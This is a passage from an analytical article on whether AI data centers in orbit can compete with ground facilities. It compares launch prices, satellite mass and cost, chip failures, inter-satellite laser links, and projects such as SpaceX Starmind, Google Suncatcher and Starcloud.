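where n is the number of doublings since then. Reaching $200 takes almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 more tonnes. Google converted this to 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year for ten years, which would bring the price to $200 around 2035. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, the price would be about $300, and the Starlink would cost about $1,200 per kilowatt a year to launch. That is still within the range of American electricity prices.

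The $300 case looks much more likely than the $200 case. SpaceX's tonnage grew 30% in 2025, and at that rate it would launch about 123,000 tonnes from 2026 to 2035. Launching the 370,000 tonnes that the $200 case requires would take growth of about 50% a year. *Starmind* (Canales 2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. (Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the Starmind license.) At 100 tonnes each, those flights would carry 14,500 tonnes a year, enough for the $300 case but well short of the 37,000 a year needed for the $200 case.

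The projection also depends heavily on the rate of decline. Google found that reasonable choices of data gave rates from 18% to 24%. At 24%, SpaceX would need about 100,000 tonnes to reach $200, but at 18% it would need about 860,000.

A more serious problem is that prices have stopped following the curve. SpaceX had launched roughly 7,400 tonnes by March 2026. Under Google's formula, that should have cut its price to about $700 per kilogram, but the list price of a Falcon 9 has risen. Prices may fall mainly when a new rocket arrives, as they did with Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy. If so, Starship's first list price will be a good test of the method.

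Google also estimated SpaceX's own launch costs from the published plans for a larger future Starship. Launch would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it discarded the rocket after every flight, about $60 if it used every part ten times, and about $15 if it used every part a hundred times. Propellant alone would cost about $8. These figures assume that refurbishing a rocket costs about 1% of its price, which Google estimated from Falcon 9. At 15%, the cost with a hundred uses would be $38 instead of $15. Falcon 9's upper stage is never recovered, so its record provides little evidence of what refurbishing Starship's upper stage would cost. If launch cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram, it could charge less than $250 and still make a 75% profit margin, the highest estimate that Google cited.

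Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stressed that this was not a full economic analysis. They left out the cost of building the satellite and its chips, since a data center on the ground also needs a building and chips. They did not count the cost of replacing failed chips or sending data to the ground either. The estimate also omits the mass of AI servers, which a Starlink doesn't carry. Adding a 1.36-tonne rack that draws 120 kW would raise the mass from 20 kg per kilowatt to about 31, and the $810 to about $1,270.

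### The satellite may cost more than the launch

At $200 per kilogram, launch would be a small part of the cost. Van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology calculated in July 2026 that launching a gigawatt of satellites at that price would cost $2 billion, using Musk's figure of 100 watts per kilogram. He put the cost of building a one-gigawatt data center on the ground at $35 billion to $60 billion. The consulting firm BCG estimated that launching a gigawatt would cost $30 billion. Its estimate is higher because it used a price of $1,500 per kilogram and its total implies satellites twice as heavy.

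Cheap launch doesn't save much by itself, though. Van Berkel put the electricity for a gigawatt data center at $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years. After a $2 billion launch bill, going to orbit would save about $1 billion, or 2 to 3% of what the ground facility cost to build. It would save more only if the satellites cost less than the buildings, power equipment and cooling systems they replace. Van Berkel's comparison doesn't include the cost of building the satellites.

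A model from spring 2026 does account for that cost. In *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability*, Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated what a megawatt of computing in orbit would weigh. He assumed solar arrays that supply 100 watts per kilogram, radiators at 77 °C that weigh 5 kg per square meter, and 25% more power than the chips use. The arrays would weigh about 17 tonnes and the radiators 12.5. Structure, propulsion, shielding and the rest would add 5 to 30 tonnes, for a total of 34 to 59 tonnes.

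Turyshev based his cost limits on a satellite mass of 40 tonnes per megawatt, or 25 watts per kilogram, a quarter of Musk's figure. He put the cost of a ground facility without its chips at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Building and launching a satellite would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total to match that. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times as much.

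The satellites Turyshev assumes may be too heavy. If van Berkel's estimate for the Starlink V3 is right, SpaceX already flies satellites with twice as many watts per kilogram, though they carry no servers. But even Turyshev's upper limit of $1,000 per kilogram is very low for a finished spacecraft. K2 Space hopes to sell its 2-tonne Mega for $15 million, or $7,500 per kilogram.

Turyshev's limits compare construction costs only, so they leave out the electricity a ground data center buys and the longer life of its building. A rough calculation can include both. Suppose the ground facility costs $12,000 per kilowatt, the low end of the range that Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, gave for the US, and lasts 15 years. That is $800 a year. Electricity and cooling might cost another $800, for a total of $1,600. A satellite that lasts five years can then cost this much:

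| Specific power | Limit for building and launch together | Left for building if launch costs $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 25 W/kg (Turyshev) | $200 per kg | Nothing |
| 50 W/kg (Starlink V3, estimated) | $400 per kg | $200 per kg |
| 100 W/kg (Musk) | $800 per kg | $600 per kg |

Charging 10% interest on both sides barely changes this. The limit at 50 watts per kilogram rises from $400 to about $450.

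No single launch price makes orbital computing pay. If a satellite supplies 100 watts per kilogram and costs $300 per kilogram to build, launch can cost up to $500 per kilogram. If it costs $800 per kilogram to build, launch would have to be free. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) argues, for the same reason, that many combinations of costs can break even, rather than there being one date or power level at which orbital computing starts to pay. It also warns that studies tend to undercount the mass of replacement hardware and packaging.

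### Chips are the largest cost of all

The limits above assume that chips cost the same in both places. At 80 H100s per 100 kW and $30,000 each, chips cost $24,000 per kilowatt, or $4,800 a year over five years. Chips therefore cost six times as much as launch at $200 per kilogram and 50 watts per kilogram. Van Berkel estimates that computing hardware makes up only 35 to 40% of a ground facility's construction cost, but the Epoch AI analysis he cites puts servers at 60% of the total cost of ownership.

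If 9% of chips in orbit fail each year, as Forethought guesses, about a fifth would be out of service on average, wasting $960 per kilowatt a year. That leaves $640 of the $1,600, which lowers the limit on the cost of building and launching a 50-watt-per-kilogram satellite to $160 per kilogram, less than the roughly $185 SpaceX hopes to reach for launch alone. The $960 somewhat overstates orbit's disadvantage, because chips on the ground fail too.

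Turyshev expressed the same problem as a penalty on the cost of each unit of computing delivered:

penalty = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

where λ is the share of satellites lost per year and T is the planned life in years. At 10% a year for five years, computing costs 27% more than if nothing failed. At 20% it costs 58% more. Turyshev also calculated a penalty of 93% for a 10% loss rate combined with chips on the ground that improve by 20% a year. That figure is less useful, because companies on the ground also keep their old chips for years.

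Analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson estimated that deploying the planned million satellites would cost trillions of dollars, The News reported. At today's prices, 80 H100s for each satellite would cost $2.4 trillion in total. Launching all the satellites at $200 per kilogram would cost $0.4 trillion if each weighed 2 tonnes.

Cooling got a lot of attention in February, but Forethought estimated that radiators and other thermal hardware would make up only 2 to 5% of an orbital data center's total cost, less than ground data centers spend on cooling over a similar period. It also expected that once launch became cheap, chip production might limit growth before launch capacity did.

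### What the data links allow

Some work would be a poor fit for orbit even if the satellites were cheap. To train a model on 8,000 racks, a company can give each rack its own copy of the model and a different batch of text. After every step, all the racks must average their corrections before continuing. For a trillion-parameter model, van Berkel assumed 12 bytes per parameter, so the racks exchange 12 terabytes at each step.

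Van Berkel compared a ground network with 8,000 satellites flying a few hundred meters apart, each linked by laser to its nearest neighbors. The chips would need about 3 milliseconds to do the calculations for a step of a million tokens (word fragments). Moving 12 terabytes from one half of the network to the other takes about 0.4 milliseconds on the ground. The same transfer over lasers like those on current Starlinks would take 5.3 seconds if each satellite had four links and 1.2 seconds if it had six, so the chips in orbit would be idle more than 99% of the time. He concluded that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much, though he called this a rough indication.

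His assumption of a million tokens per step is pessimistic, since Meta used up to 16 million to train Llama 3. That many tokens would give the chips 48 milliseconds of work per exchange, and the 10-terabit links Google wants would shorten the exchange to 12 milliseconds if each satellite had six. Training looks possible on those numbers, but nobody has flown such a link or kept 8,000 satellites in formation, and messages would still have to hop through many satellites. Van Berkel considered even ten years optimistic for competitive training of the largest models, which seems reasonable.

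Serving a finished model is much easier, especially if it fits on one satellite. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) examines splitting the work between several satellites. In one method, one satellite reads the user's prompt and another writes the answer. The first sends its working memory to the second once per request. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, that is about 12.6 gigabytes, which takes a second to send at 100 gigabits per second and an eighth of a second at 800. Distance adds little delay, only 3 milliseconds per 1,000 km.

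The other method splits every layer of the model between two satellites, so that they exchange messages at each layer for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 94 such layers. At a distance of 100 km, light alone would need

94 × 2 × 100 km ÷ 299,792 km/s = 0.063 seconds

per token, which limits the answer to 16 tokens per second. Troch and colleagues found that to write 100 tokens per second without losing more than a tenth of the time to communication, the satellites have to be within 1 to 3 km of each other. Google's formation would be close enough. Blue Origin's satellites, 45 to 170 km apart, would manage only about 9 to 35 tokens per second this way, so each would have to run whole models by itself or split the work by the first method.

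Under Turyshev's assumptions, the link to the ground could carry far more text than a satellite's chips would produce. He assumed a 200-gigabit-per-second laser, in contact with a ground station 20% of the time, and four stations that each have clear skies half the time. After other losses, the link averages 26 gigabits per second. A 100 kW satellite could then exchange 148 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour of computing, while a chip that writes 1,000 tokens per second produces only about 12 megabytes of text per kilowatt-hour. The link could still limit video and jobs that constantly read large files stored on Earth.

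Delay wouldn't bother most users either. Troch and colleagues calculated that a signal's round trip would take 5 milliseconds for someone directly under a dawn-dusk orbit and about 80 for someone 10,000 km away, using relay satellites. An AI agent that called a hundred tools on the ground, one after another, would lose at most 8 seconds.

In *When to compute in space*, Thummala and Falco (2025) combined 15 weighted measures, including reliability, cost and delay, into a single score for choosing where to compute. They demonstrated the method on training with Google's TPUs, but they made up the inputs, so the scores are not evidence about Suncatcher. A ground data center scored 0.784, an orbital cluster 0.675 and a combination of the two 0.352. The ground data center scored highest even though they assumed that training would be cheaper in orbit, at $10 per unit of work against $12 on the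 ground.

In the other example, a satellite had to detect intrusions into its own systems within a quarter of a second. That limit ruled out a data center on the ground at any price. An orbital data center scored 0.745 and the satellite's own computer scored 0.742, which is effectively a tie.

### Musk's two to three years

When Musk announced the merger, he forecast that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, which means by February 2029 at the latest. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had expressed doubts the month before the announcement. Condon and O'Brien reported that he was answering a question about alternatives to building data centers in the US, where local opposition was growing.

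The best argument for Musk is that chips not sent to orbit might sit in a warehouse, if he is right that there will be more chips than power to run them. This has little to do with cheap energy. At $2 an hour, H100s using a kilowatt of power earn about $14,000 a year, or $9,200 after the $4,800 annual cost of the chips. At 50 watts per kilogram and $1,500 per kilogram, launch would cost $6,000 a year over five years. The remainder would cover building the satellite if it cost less than $800 per kilogram. Orbital computing could then be profitable at a launch price several times Google's target.

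But a company with $9,200 to spare could also pay about $1 per kilowatt-hour for electricity on Earth, four times the top of Google's range. That would be enough to buy solar panels and batteries, or to outbid other buyers for gas turbines. The company could also spend some of the money on gaining local residents' support. In January, Smith was urging technology companies to pay the full costs of their data centers instead of leaving them to taxpayers, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft’s Brad Smith pushes Big Tech to ‘pay our way’* (2026). The strongest reason to share his doubts about orbit is that almost any shortage that would justify its price would also justify expensive solutions on the ground.

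Musk's date is very unlikely to hold. SpaceX plans to launch its first Starmind satellite in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. That would leave it little more than a year before February 2029 to start reusing Starship's upper stage routinely, cut its satellite costs to a few hundred dollars per kilogram and find out how long the chips last.

Smith gave no date, so his claim could hold for years and then prove wrong in the late 2030s. OpenAI's Sam Altman, a rival of Musk's, took a position between the two. 3DTested reported that he called orbital data centers "ridiculous" for now, because of launch costs and because broken chips can't be fixed, but said they would make sense someday. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said that computing on Earth is more practical for now, although Nvidia is supplying the computers for Starmind.

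### SpaceX's cost and everyone else's price

SpaceX could meet these thresholds more easily than its customers could. If Starship's cost fell to $185 per kilogram, launching its own satellites at 50 watts per kilogram would cost SpaceX $740 per kilowatt a year. A rival paying $1,500 per kilogram would spend $6,000, and the difference of $5,260 is more than the chips cost. The rival could close that gap only with satellites that supplied eight times as much power per kilogram.

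The gap between SpaceX's own launch cost and the price it charges customers overstates its advantage as long as Starship flights are scarce. If a customer would pay $1,500 per kilogram for a flight, SpaceX gives up that money when it launches its own satellites, so its effective cost is also $1,500 per kilogram. The advantage becomes real once SpaceX can offer more flights than outside customers want to buy. That could happen quickly, since those customers already account for only about a quarter of its launches.

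Competition would do the most to narrow the gap, even from a rocket more expensive than Starship. If Blue Origin offered launches at $800 per kilogram and had room for more customers, SpaceX would have trouble charging much more. For now, Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket is grounded, and Amazon has booked much of its future capacity.

A rival can also save money on chips. Google designs its own, while SpaceX's first satellites will carry Nvidia's. If Google's chips cost it half as much for the same computing, it would save $2,400 per kilowatt a year. With otherwise identical satellites, that would cancel out SpaceX's launch cost advantage at any launch price below about $785 per kilogram. SpaceX also wants to make its own chips, which would eliminate Google's advantage, but it has not yet built the factory. Starcloud buys both its chips and its launches, so it has no such saving.

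### The projects side by side

Five of the seven American projects have put hardware in space, all on SpaceX's Falcon 9. The other two, SpaceX and Blue Origin, have their own large rockets but have not launched a data center satellite. The Chinese projects have the most satellites in orbit, but one Starmind satellite would have far more computing power than all 23 of them combined.

| Project | Launches | Rocket used so far | In orbit, December 2026 | Planned scale | Next dated step |
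|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Starmind | Own | None yet | None | 1,000,000 satellites | First satellite, late 2027 |
| Google Suncatcher | Bought | Falcon 9 | 1 prototype | No total announced; example cluster of 81 | Two satellites, 2027 |
| Blue Origin Sunrise | Own | None yet | None | 51,600 satellites | New Glenn's return to flight, 22 January 2027 at the earliest |
| Starcloud | Bought | Falcon 9 | 1 satellite | 88,000 satellites | Two Starcloud-2 satellites, 2027 |
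| Lonestar | Bought | Falcon 9 | None confirmed | 6 lunar storage satellites | Second StarVault payload, 2027 |
| Axiom Space | Bought | Falcon 9 | 2 nodes and a prototype on the space station | Megawatts after 2030 | Space station node, 2027 |
| K2 Space | Bought | Falcon 9 | 1 satellite, not a data center | Up to 100 satellites a year | Three Trinity satellites, 2027 |
| CASC | Own | None yet | None | About 1 GW | Whole system, 2030 |
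| Beijing institute | Bought in China | Kinetica-1 | 1 test satellite | 16 GW | First constellation, end of 2027 |
| Zhejiang Lab Three-Body | Bought in China | Long March 2D, Kinetica-1 | 14 satellites | 1,000 satellites | Full constellation, end of 2032 |
| ADA Space | Bought in China | Long March 2D, Zhuque-2E | 20 satellites, 12 of them shared with Three-Body | 2,800 satellites | About 1,000 satellites, before 2030 |
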